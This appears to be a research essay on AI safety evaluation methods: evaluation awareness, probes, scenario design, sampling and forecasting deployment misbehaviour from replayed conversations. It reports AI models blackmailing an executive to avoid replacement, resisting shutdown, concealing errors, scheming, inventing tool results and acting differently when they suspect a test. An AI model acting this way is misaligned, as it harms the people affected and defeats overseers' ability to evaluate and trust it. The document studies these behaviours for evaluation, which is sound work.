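The task can reveal a test even when the setting is convincing. Souly and colleagues point out that this is less of a problem if the model also does such tasks in real use, because it would then flag those real tasks as possible tests too. The problem is serious for rare and dangerous situations, which a model may rarely encounter outside tests.

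In the same study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the scenario might be a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. The count for GPT-5 was zero, but it is not comparable because the researchers could not read the model's reasoning.

A model can mention that a scenario might be a test without believing that it is one. Models often raised the possibility, went on with the task, and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. The count also includes passing remarks and suspicions that the user is trying to manipulate the model.

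**Internal activity.** A model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, recorded the activations for 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt said that the model was talking to a real user and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and a probe measures how far a new prompt's activations lie along that direction. In all six open models they studied, the best such probe separated real user prompts from benchmark questions with a score above 0.7.

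When Heidari and colleagues gave the models questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's responses contained no verbal sign of evaluation awareness. The probe's scores correlated only weakly with these signs (below 0.19), and mostly no better than a random direction's did. This is partly because the signs were so rare. If 5% of responses contained one, even a probe that ranked all of those responses above the rest would reach a correlation of only about 0.38.

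A probe can also respond to format. User chats and benchmark questions differ in style, so a probe can separate them by style alone. Nayan and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. When they reworded questions about whether a model was under its developer's oversight, one Gemma model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%. A probe trained on the original wording still separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, with a score of at least 0.98. The activations contained the information even when the model answered incorrectly.

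### What the blackmail runs can't show

None of these three measures shows whether a model acts differently when it thinks it is being tested. The best-known evidence comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch and colleagues gave a model access to a company's email, where it could learn that an executive planned to replace it and was hiding an affair. The model blackmailed the executive much more often in runs where it wrote that the situation was real than in runs where it wrote that it was being tested.

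These runs don't establish that the model would blackmail people at the higher rate in real use. Like the participants in Orne's experiment, they were not assigned to their groups. All the runs began with the same instructions and were grouped by what the model happened to write. Something else in its reasoning may have led both to the remark and to the choice.

Suppose that half of 100 runs contain long, careful reasoning and half contain short reasoning. These figures are invented.

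| Reasoning | Runs | Model writes "test" | Model writes "real" | Blackmail rate, whatever it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 50 | 40 | 10 | 10% |
| Short | 50 | 10 | 40 | 60% |

Within each row, the remark makes no difference to the rate of blackmail. But an evaluator who compares all the "test" runs with all the "real" runs gets

test: (40 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.6) ÷ 50 = 20%

real: (10 × 0.1 + 40 × 0.6) ÷ 50 = 50%

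The 30-point gap comes entirely from the kind of reasoning. The causation may also be reversed. A model already leaning toward blackmail may write that the situation is real as part of its justification, and one leaning against it may add that the situation could be a test.

The pattern is still a reason for concern, since we would see it if the model did hold back in tests. A better experiment would copy the first part of the model's reasoning, insert a sentence saying either that the situation is real or that it is a test, chosen at random, and let the model continue. The model might not have written that sentence there itself, but the evaluator would control which sentence each run contained.

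*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), which found that a model's stated awareness of being tested has a limited effect on its behavior. This fits what Souly and colleagues saw in their transcripts, where a mention of a test was often one remark among many. But a model could recognize a test without mentioning it, so these findings don't show that recognition in general is harmless.

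The institute's study can't settle the question either. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models, so they had no misconduct to compare between runs where a model suspected a test and runs where it didn't. They acknowledge that a model that sabotages research only when confident of escaping detection would have produced the same result.

### Experiments that control what the model reads

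Garg and colleagues avoided the sorting problem by having four open models answer every request with each of five introductions. They used 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests in English and five Indian languages. One introduction was just a plain sentence calling the model a helpful assistant, and the other four added a note.

| Added note | Change in refusals of harmful requests | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
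|---|---|---|
| This is a formal safety evaluation, scored by reviewers | +13.8 points | +3.9 points |
| The same information as a configuration tag | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| An AI safety team reviews the logged responses | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| Responses are logged for service quality | +2.5 | +0.4 |

The explicit statement raised refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language. The last note in the table serves as a control, because it also adds a sentence and says that someone is recording the responses. It had only a small effect, so extra text and monitoring account for little of the increase.

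This is good evidence that such statements change how models act, but not that models act differently because they believe they are being tested. The notes with the larger effects also mention safety or a policy review, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat that mention as a request for caution. A note announcing a test of helpfulness would help separate the two explanations. If it lowered refusals, the subject of the test would matter more than the fact of being tested.

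Nayan and colleagues also varied what models read. They gave 35 models 200 harmful requests and measured how often the models complied.

| Wording | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 18.0% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

The models became more cautious both when they read that the situation was real and when they read that it was a test with a grader. Compliance was slightly lower in the first case, so this experiment doesn't support Nayan and colleagues' conclusion that benchmarks overstate how safely models behave in real use.

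Calling a situation hypothetical hardly changed average compliance across models, but it raised compliance by 30 points in one mid-sized Qwen model. In a separate experiment on one small DeepSeek model, outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% when the researchers presented the same tasks as hypothetical instead of real. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in ambiguous answers rather than in clear compliance.

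A model can take a scenario for a test in two ways. If it infers that its safety is being graded, it may act more carefully. If it infers that the people and events are invented, it may be less likely to refuse, because nobody can get hurt. Some people in FeldmanHall and colleagues' imaginary shock experiment may have reasoned in the second way. Suspicion could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, though evaluators usually assume it makes the model look safer.

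Researchers can also steer a model, which means changing its internal activity without changing the text. They do this by adding the direction found by a probe to the model's activations as it runs. Heidari and colleagues found that steering models toward evaluation made them mention tests more often. Nayan and colleagues also measured behavior. Harmful requests to a Llama model succeeded 7.5 percentage points less often when they steered it toward deployment, and 7.5 points more often when they steered it toward evaluation. Steering in random directions had no such effect.

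This shows that the direction influences what the model does. But its effect is the opposite of the one Garg and colleagues got by announcing a safety test. The steering may have made the requests seem less real, or disturbed the model's judgment in some other way, since it also made the model worse at telling tests from real use.

The one strong correlation among Nayan and colleagues' measures is also reassuring. Models that were better at recognizing tests tended to change their compliance less when harmful requests were reworded (a correlation of −0.79), and differences in model size did not explain this. We might expect the reverse if recognizing a test normally led models to adjust their conduct. However, the models were all open and fairly small, and the wordings stated the context outright, so the result is weak evidence of how a frontier model behaves when it works out for itself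 that an inbox is fake.

### Would the bounding method work for models?

An evaluator could adapt the method by telling the model at random either that a scenario is real or that it is a test. In the delivery case, suppose the model falsifies 18% of reports when told the customer is real and 6% when told the customer is invented. If the assumptions hold, the falsification rate unaffected by suspicion of a test lies between 6% and 18%.

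The first assumption has already failed in one case. With no statement, the models in Nayan and colleagues' experiment complied with 18.0% of harmful requests, well above the 12.2% and 13.2% measured with the two statements. The researchers did not design these statements as opposing hints, but an evaluator who used them that way would have got a narrow and misleading interval. Any attempt to bound the effect of suspicion therefore also needs runs with no statement, to check that their compliance rate lies between the other two.

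Random statements do identify one thing reliably, which is the effect of reading the statement. Getting from there to the effect of believing it takes a further step. Suppose the notice that the customer is real raises the share of runs in which the model treats the work as real from 50% to 90%, and raises falsification from 10% to 18%. If the notice affects conduct only through that belief, then the belief raises falsification by

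(18 − 10) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 20 points

It is hard to defend the assumption that telling a model a customer is real changes only whether it takes the scenario for a test. The notice also draws attention to the harm that a false report would do, and it may raise suspicion because real customers seldom announce that they are real. The evaluator also needs a trustworthy measure of whether the model treated the work as real, and neither the model's mentions of being tested nor probes provide one yet.

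An evaluator could copy the original method more closely by hinting at the wanted answer, but models may respond to the hint more strongly than people do. People treat a researcher's expectation as a mild suggestion, and many don't notice it, whereas developers train models to act on what they read. In Taraz and colleagues' simulated office, a strong confidentiality instruction almost eliminated disclosures. If a hint worked even partly like an instruction, the bounds could run from almost never to almost always, which would be too wide to be useful.

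Telling a model that an invented scenario is real is also a lie. De Quidt and colleagues note that deception can ruin the bounding method, because participants who are used to second-guessing researchers will ignore the hints. Orne encountered this distrust in 1962, when a student told him, "Psychologists always lie!" Models may learn such distrust from published papers, as with broken promises of donations. They would then take the assurance that a scenario is real as a sign of a test, and could doubt the same assurance when it is true.

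Souly and colleagues describe a researcher who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to help edit transcripts so that models being tested would report that they were in real use. Sonnet refused, citing concerns about tricking models and about the integrity of evaluations, and agreed only after the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered. A pre-release version of Opus 4.5 refused even with the explanation. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that evaluators who rely on AI assistants to build their tests may find deceptive designs harder to carry out.

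De Quidt and colleagues kept their hints truthful by telling participants what they expected from people "who are shown these instructions". Because the instructions included the hint, the researchers really did expect more from one group and less from the other. An evaluator can truthfully announce a test in some runs and say nothing in others. If the model falsifies less often after the announcement, the unannounced test did not have the full effect of an announced one. If the rate doesn't change, either the announcement has no influence or the model had already taken the scenario for a test.

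To tell a model truthfully that its work might be real, an evaluator has to make some of it real. The supplier could mix real delivery reports with simulated ones, have an employee check every report before it goes out, and tell the model what share of the jobs are real. Varying that share between 10%, 50% and 90% would show whether falsification depends on the chance that a report is real, much as the organizers of the baseball card vote varied the chance that a vote would count. This is feasible for delivery reports, where a checker can catch the errors, but not for blackmail, because no evaluator would let a model threaten a real executive.

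## How should scenarios be varied and sampled?

Evaluators who want to know why a model misbehaves should vary the features of a scenario independently. If they want to know how often it misbehaves, they need many different scenarios, drawn from the kinds of situations the model will meet in use. A single striking scenario can show that a behavior is possible, but running it repeatedly cannot show why the behavior happens or how common it is in use.

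In the blackmail test from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 96% of runs. That figure alone can't show how much the model's choice depended on the threat of replacement, the compromising secret or the lack of other options.

### Eight versions of one case

Suppose an AI agent finds an error in a report it has written for a client. It can correct the error or conceal it. An evaluator varies three features, each with two levels: the deadline, the harm the error would do to the client, and the chance that someone discovers it. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. With invented figures, the agent conceals the error in these shares of runs:

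| Deadline | Harm to the client | Discovery unlikely | Discovery likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week away | Small | 16% | 8% |
| A week away | Large | 8% | 4% |
| An hour away | Small | 48% | 16% |
| An hour away | Large | 32% | 12% |

The effect of a feature is the average of the four versions at one level minus the average of the four at the other:

short deadline: (48 + 16 + 32 + 12) ÷ 4 − (16 + 8 + 8 + 4) ÷ 4 = 27 − 9 = +18 points

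large harm: (8 + 4 + 32 + 12) ÷ 4 − (16 + 8 + 48 + 16) ÷ 4 = 14 − 22 = −8 points

likely discovery: (8 + 4 + 16 + 12) ÷ 4 − (16 + 8 + 48 + 32) ÷ 4 = 10 − 26 = −16 points

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Here the effect of a short deadline depends on the chance of discovery:

discovery unlikely: (48 + 32) ÷ 2 − (16 + 8) ÷ 2 = 40 − 12 = 28 points

discovery likely: (16 + 12) ÷ 2 − (8 + 4) ÷ 2 = 14 − 6 = 8 points

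The interaction is the 20-point difference. A firm that can't extend its deadlines could therefore remove most of their effect by checking the reports.

An evaluator who tested only the worst version would report 48% concealment and learn none of this. Changing one feature at a time from that version would also mislead, because making discovery likely lowers concealment there by 32 points, twice its average effect. The full design also makes better use of the runs, because with 100 runs of each version, every effect is estimated by comparing 400 runs with 400 others.

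### Seven million combinations

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, used this design on a large scale in *Propensity Inference*. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something that people there would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the AI down. In each workplace they varied 12 features, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, and whether anyone would review its actions. Each feature had two to eight levels, giving more than seven million combinations per workplace. They drew combinations at random, as Rossi did with his invented families, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models.

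Stated goals, goal conflicts and direct instructions had the largest effects. When a stated goal or goal conflict clearly changed how a model behaved in a particular workplace, it increased misconduct in 92% of cases. The misconduct's chance of success made little difference. This is some evidence that the models responded more to prominent parts of the story than to the consequences of their actions. But the researchers often described conflicts over several paragraphs and mentioned the chance of success only briefly. A scenario tests a feature only as it is worded, so a weak effect may be due to the wording alone.

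Järviniemi and colleagues measure effects in odds instead of percentage points, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than one from 50% to 54%. The choice of scale can alter an interaction. In the example of the client's report, a short deadline raises the rate of concealment by 28 percentage points when discovery is unlikely and by 8 points when it is likely. The same deadline multiplies the odds of concealment by 4.9 ((0.40 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.12 ÷ 0.88)) and 2.6, respectively, so the interaction is still there but looks smaller.

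Varying the chance of discovery has had different effects in different studies. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* varied the stated probability of an audit from 0 to 95% in the blackmail scenario, and harmful behavior fell by 18 to 49 points in three frontier models. Järviniemi and colleagues found only weak and inconsistent effects when they implied that people would review the model's actions. The results could differ because of the models, the story, or the use of an explicit probability rather than a hint, and researchers can't separate these explanations if they use only one story.

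Revising scenarios to elicit misconduct can also distort the estimated effects of their features. The models in *Propensity Inference* rarely misbehaved at first, so the researchers revised the scenarios. If an evaluator keeps rewriting the one-hour version of the report case until the agent conceals the error, then removes the deadline, concealment will probably fall even if deadlines have no general effect, because the wording was tuned to the one-hour version. Järviniemi and colleagues call this circular analysis. To limit it, they tested each revision on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

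Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) sampled scenarios less carefully in *SchemeArena*. They assembled 400 scenarios with four varied features, but kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it when given a long-term goal and a hint. This selection raises the overall scheming rate. It also favors scenarios in which giving the model a goal happens to produce scheming, so the benchmark probably overstates the effect of goals. The four features appear in seven setups instead of every combination, which leaves many interactions unknown. The automatic judge's published accuracy and precision are both 83.03% and its recall is 100%, which is possible only if it labeled every run in the human-checked sample as scheming. That check therefore doesn't show that the judge can recognize a run without scheming.

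### Odd combinations, order and detail

Crossing every feature with every other produces some combinations that seldom occur. A client who stands to lose a lot will usually check the report, so large harm with little chance of discovery may seem implausible. But if researchers drop those two versions, the remaining versions with unlikely discovery all involve small harm and average 32%, while those with likely discovery involve both levels of harm and average 10%. The 22-point gap therefore includes part of the effect of harm. Comparing only the small-harm versions is fair and gives 32 − 12 = 20 points, but it doesn't measure the effect of discovery when the harm is large. It is better to drop only combinations that contradict themselves.

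People seem to tolerate some oddity in scenarios. In *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2022) repeated three political science experiments with more than 8,000 respondents. One measured how much support for a nuclear strike depended on its effectiveness. Replacing Syria with Bolivia, an unlikely target, didn't detectably change that effect. With models, an odd combination may also reveal that the scenario is a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found that goal conflicts and threats also affected how often Claude 4.5 models mentioned being tested, changing the odds by up to a factor of about two. Evaluators can analyze such remarks as a second outcome alongside misconduct.

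A person who rates eight vignettes may judge the later ones against the earlier ones, so researchers randomize the order. Evaluators of AI can avoid this problem by starting every run in a new conversation, but the order of items within a prompt still matters. Opus 5.5, for example, refused the risk test far more often when the gamble came before the safe option. Evaluators should therefore randomize the order of the options and, in a simulated office, the order of the emails.

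The right amount of detail in a scenario depends on its purpose. Brutger and colleagues found that adding details relevant to the topic made effects smaller without reversing them, while irrelevant filler had no significant influence. Respondents who read longer versions were also worse at recalling the feature the researchers had varied. Brutger and colleagues suggest a short description for showing that an effect exists, and a more detailed one for learning how much it matters among other considerations. They also found that calling a scenario hypothetical did not change the effects, which removes one reason to deceive respondents.

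Models don't all react to extra detail in the same way. In *Propensity Inference*, irrelevant material raised the rate of misconduct in Anthropic's models, lowered it in Meta's, and made almost no difference in Google's. The study's equation doesn't estimate whether extra material weakens the effects of the other features, which Brutger and colleagues measured in people. An evaluator can find out by varying length as another feature and including its interactions with the others in the equation.

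### Why extra runs don't replace extra scenarios

Eight versions of the report case are still one story about one agent and one client. To estimate how often a model conceals errors in general, the evaluator needs other stories, and has to treat them as a sample from all those that could have been written. If the evaluator draws k scenarios at random and runs each of them n times, the variance of the average rate is

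s²/k + e²/(kn)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the true rates across scenarios, and e² is the variance of single runs around their scenario's rate. More runs shrink only the second term.

Suppose the average rate is about 28%, s is 0.2 and e² is 0.16. The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is then:

| Scenarios (k) | Runs of each (n) | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
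| 10 | 10 | 100 | 7.5 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 6.4 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |

If the variance between scenarios is 0.04, the standard error with ten scenarios can't fall below √(0.04 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.06, or about 6 percentage points, however many times each scenario is run. An evaluator who runs each scenario 100 times and treats the 1,000 results as independent will report a standard error of 1.4 percentage points instead of 6.4.

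In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark pointed out that language researchers tested people on a small set of words, checked whether the result would hold for other people, and assumed it would hold for other words. Charles Judd, Jacob Westfall and David Kenny showed in 2012 that social psychologists were making the same mistake with stimuli such as photographs of faces. Their remedy was a statistical model that treats both the participants and the stimuli as random samples. If an evaluator cares only about the ten scenarios tested, because the agent will never face any others, the choice of scenarios adds no uncertainty, and extra runs of those scenarios are enough to make the estimate precise.

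Estimating an effect can take fewer stories than estimating an overall rate. If every story appears with both a short and a long deadline, differences between the stories' overall rates cancel out, and the stories differ only in how much the deadline matters. If the deadline's effect has a standard deviation of 5 points across stories, ten stories with many runs each give a standard error of about 1.6 points (5 ÷ √10).

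The stories still need to be a sample. In their pooled analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues assume that each feature has the same effect in every workplace, so the margins of error apply to those 11 workplaces and are too narrow for new ones. The 11 also cover only six jobs. The researchers consider this a major limit on their evidence and explain that few settings could accommodate all 12 features. Evaluators therefore must choose between varying more features and writing more stories.

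*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues at Google Research, 2026) uses many more scenarios. The researchers adapted 155 statements from psychological questionnaires about traits such as empathy and impulsiveness. A language model turned each statement into 16 situational judgment tests, which are short dilemmas with two possible courses of action. Human reviewers approved 2,262 of these tests. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people who judged it preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

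Each of 25 models answered every dilemma 20 times. Even on dilemmas that divided people evenly, more than 91% of a model's answers to the same dilemma agreed, on average. A model's rate in a given dilemma is therefore usually close to 0 or 100%, which makes s much larger than 0.2. For a model that recommends the impulsive action half the time overall, s would be at least 0.41. At that value, running each dilemma 20 times instead of once would reduce the variance of the average by about 31%, while using 20 times as many dilemmas would reduce it by 95%.

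The 2,262 dilemmas that Taubenfeld and colleagues used are less varied than 2,262 independent ones would be, because they come in groups of 16 that share a statement. They also aren't a sample of the advice that people really ask for. Most models chose the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas about impulsiveness, although all of them had rated themselves as fairly unimpulsive. Whether half is a lot depends on how the dilemmas were written, since almost anyone will choose the impulsive action if waiting has serious drawbacks. The researchers partly dealt with this by using only dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed.

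### Taking situations from real life

The psychologist Egon Brunswik argued that researchers should sample situations, as well as people, from the environment they want to draw conclusions about. He called this representative design. It keeps together features that occur together in life, such as old age and a higher risk of certain diseases, whereas a factorial design deliberately varies them independently. This makes a factorial design better for estimating the effect of each feature, while a representative design is better for estimating how often a behavior occurs in that environment. An evaluator can combine the two by drawing real jobs at random and then varying one feature, such as the deadline, within each job. For language models, the situations can come from records of real conversations.

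*Evaluating self-triage accuracy of laypeople, symptom-assessment apps, and large language models* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) applied Brunswik's idea to medical vignettes, using a method called RepVig. Many earlier tests of symptom-checking apps had used the same 45 cases, which clinicians had written using textbooks. Kopka and colleagues instead collected 8,794 posts from a forum where people ask doctors for advice, and drew from them at random until they had 45 usable cases with a realistic mix of symptoms.

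| Correct advice on how urgently to seek care | Forum cases | Clinicians' cases |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 62.4% | 60.9% |
| Symptom-checking apps | 67.8% | 48.9% |
| Language models | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Kopka and colleagues report that the differences for apps and language models are statistically significant. But their analysis treats the people, apps and models as samples and not the cases, which is the mistake Clark described. The published figures allow a rough correction. For the five language models, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.42 across the forum cases and 0.34 across the clinicians' cases, so the standard error of the difference is

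√((0.42² + 0.34²) ÷ 45) ≈ 0.08

The 10-point gap could therefore easily be due to which cases were in each set. For the apps, the same calculation gives a standard error of 5 points, so the 19-point gap is unlikely to have the same explanation. The type of case also changed the ranking of the language models, but all five scored within 3.4 points of each other on the forum cases, so their order there means little.

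Representative sampling seldom catches rare events. The published percentages imply that only two of the 45 forum cases were emergencies, so the study provides little evidence of how well anyone recognizes one. The problem is worse for rare misconduct. An evaluator who draws 300 real jobs at random and finds no misconduct can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%. At that rate, an agent that does a million jobs could still commit misconduct in up to 10,000 of them.

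### What one extreme scenario can show

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with 1960s and 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan, but nobody had counted how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense. Herbert Terrace later recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed with the trainers. Nim's celebrated 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated request for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it.

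Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming relies too much on anecdotes, lacks control conditions and clear theories, and exaggerates its results. They object to elaborate stories like the blackmail scenario because these show that a model can behave harmfully but show little about how often it would do so in less contrived situations.

Some studies tell a model to finish a task and also to shut itself down, then treat any resistance to shutdown as a danger sign. A factorial design could include a control by varying the story, so that the same conflict also occurs in a harmless one where the model must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If models wavered just as often over desserts, the shutdown results would be evidence about conflicting instructions and not about self-preservation.

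Some researchers who build extreme scenarios accept that estimating what a model tends to do requires such controls, but they argue that a safety test can have a more modest purpose. If a developer believes that its model never blackmails anyone, one clear case disproves that, whatever the rate. Summerfield and colleagues answer that one case may be an accident, like a tennis player's single wrong line call. That objection is weak when the behavior occurs in 96% of runs.

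A more serious difficulty is that a persistent researcher might be able to lead a model into almost any behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that resistance to shutdown could then reflect a general vulnerability to carefully crafted prompts rather than a specific tendency to resist shutdown. A developer would want to fix either fault, but the two would lead to different behavior in new situations. An extreme scenario is more informative if the researchers report how many versions they tried, and if the behavior disappears when they remove only the threat.

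*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends artificial scenarios on the grounds that they reveal which framings produce a dangerous behavior and how easily. That is a good argument for testing many framings, but not for relying on one. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* argues that real use also includes bizarre situations, because of common prompting techniques and the design and faults of scaffolds. This makes strange scenarios more relevant, but their importance still depends on how often such situations arise:

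expected incidents = number of jobs × share of jobs in that situation × rate of misconduct in it

Suppose a model does ten million jobs and misbehaves half the time in a certain situation. We should expect five incidents if one job in a million involves that situation, and 5,000 if one in a thousand does. Testing the model in an extreme scenario estimates only how often it misbehaves once the situation arises, and only if it treats the invented situation as it would a real one.

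The defense works only for tests that find misconduct. *From 8B to Frontier* reports that several recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, misbehaved in at most 1% of runs in every condition tested. This may be a real improvement, but the blackmail scenario has been public since 2025, so developers may have trained their models on it or on close copies. Only unpublished scenarios can show whether the improvement extends further. In the same tests, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, never blackmailed anyone but leaked secrets 49% of the time.

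## Can scenario results be checked against behavior in deployment?

AI developers can check their tests against real behavior more easily than survey researchers can, because they keep records of what released models say to users. Field studies of people depended on rare benchmarks such as the Swiss citizenship votes. A chatbot company can sample hundreds of thousands of conversations, count how often a model misbehaved, and compare the count with its forecast. In the most detailed comparison so far, OpenAI's forecasts usually got the direction of large changes right, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change. Severe misbehavior is also too rare in these records to check the tests for the most dangerous behavior.

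### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation. Researchers give a new model the opening of real past conversations, rather than invented situations, and measure its next response. In the delivery case, the supplier would take last year's report jobs, stop each one just before the old model wrote the report, and have the new model write it instead. Nobody would send the new reports.

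The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They cut off each conversation after that message and have the new model reply. An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. For each kind on the list, the researchers fix a grading prompt, and another model uses it to label the replies. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for deployment. After release, the same grader labels the new model's replies to real users. The grader has to be the same both times, because a stricter one would show a difference even if the model behaved identically.

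OpenAI's study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior, from producing hateful content to inventing tool results. They left out conversations with file attachments, business accounts, and traffic from other companies' software, so automated delivery reports would probably not be in the sample.

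The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes, so they couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the results. The researchers made only the first set before release, and it had no statistically reliable advantage over either of the simpler methods described below. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and 5.2 were retrospective.

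### How accurate were the forecasts?

The first simpler method uses Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's name for real prompts it selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. They cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three model changes, the real rate of a behavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Across all 27 changes, including the smaller ones, the replays were right in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16.

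Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism. Every model had a failure rate of zero on those prompts, so they couldn't be used to detect any change. In the ten cases that don't involve extremism, the replays were right nine times and the challenging prompts seven. Prompts that every model passes are a real weakness in the test, but harder ones might fix it.

The second method, which assumes that each behavior will be as common with the new model as with the old one, was much harder to outperform.

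| Behavior (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

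The replays came closer to the actual rates than the old rates did for 11 of the 20 behaviors, and the overall comparison gave no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66). They were closer for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rate changed less. We would expect this pattern if the replays detect real changes but add some error of their own. That makes them useful as a warning, but a developer can't know before release which behaviors will change enough for the warning to be reliable.

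The overall result also depends heavily on a few behaviors, because the scoring gives more weight to common ones. The replays' success on tool results almost exactly offset their failure on untrue facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Excluding only untrue facts would have put the replays ahead. An earlier version of the analysis overstated the replays' performance because someone had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for untrue facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The researchers report that correcting the error worsened their own method's result.

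Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some behaviors are always common and others always rare. In the published figures, GPT-5.4's real rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the forecasts and about 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates.

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. It first appeared with GPT-5.1. The automated audit would have found it before that model's release, which is encouraging because nobody had thought to write a scenario about it. But the forecast rate for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, and the actual rate tripled instead of falling as forecast.

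### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model have different conversations, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate the two, the researchers waited until GPT-5.4 had conversations of its own and replayed those with GPT-5.4 as well. The error then splits into two factors:

forecast ÷ real rate = (replay of old conversations ÷ replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations ÷ real rate)

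The first factor shows the effect of using old conversations. The second compares the same model on the same kind of conversation, so it shows the effect of the replay itself.

Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, a replay of new conversations gives 10, and a replay of old ones gives 20. Using old conversations doubles the estimate (20 ÷ 10), and the replay conditions halve it (10 ÷ 20). The forecast is correct only because these two errors cancel, and they may not cancel in the next forecast.

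For GPT-5.4, most of the largest errors came from the replay conditions. With perfect replay conditions, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The software that generated the replies differed from the software ChatGPT uses. The researchers suspect this difference caused the errors, and they have since changed the software. The problem therefore looks fixable, but only new forecasts can show how much the change helps.

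Deployment rates also change while the model stays the same. For a typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although the largest shifts coincided with new models. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT's instructions during the period. A deployment rate is therefore an average over particular weeks, and a forecast that is accurate for March could be wrong for June.

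### Converting test scores into deployment rates

Developers can also use deployment records to estimate real rates from scores on an invented test. Suppose three successive models falsify delivery reports in 40%, 20% and 10% of simulated jobs, and in 2%, 1% and 0.5% of real ones. The simulated rate is 20 times the real rate for each model, so a fourth model that falsifies 5% of simulated reports should falsify about 0.25% of real ones. This is safer than what economists do when they estimate a calibration factor for one good and apply it to another, because here the test and the behavior stay the same.

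Williams and colleagues converted the scores on the challenging prompts in a similar way. For each kind of content, they fitted this equation to GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2:

log(real rate) = a × log(test score) + b

If a is 1, the real rate is a constant fraction of the score, as in the delivery example. If a is 0.5, the score has to fall to a quarter of its value for the real rate to halve. The researchers then entered GPT-5.4's scores.

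| Content (cases per 100,000 replies) | Converted test score | Replays | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |

The replays were closer for six of the nine kinds of content, and the converted scores were closer for the other three. The difference favors the replays (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation, because they corrected a mistake in the converted scores after seeing the outcomes.

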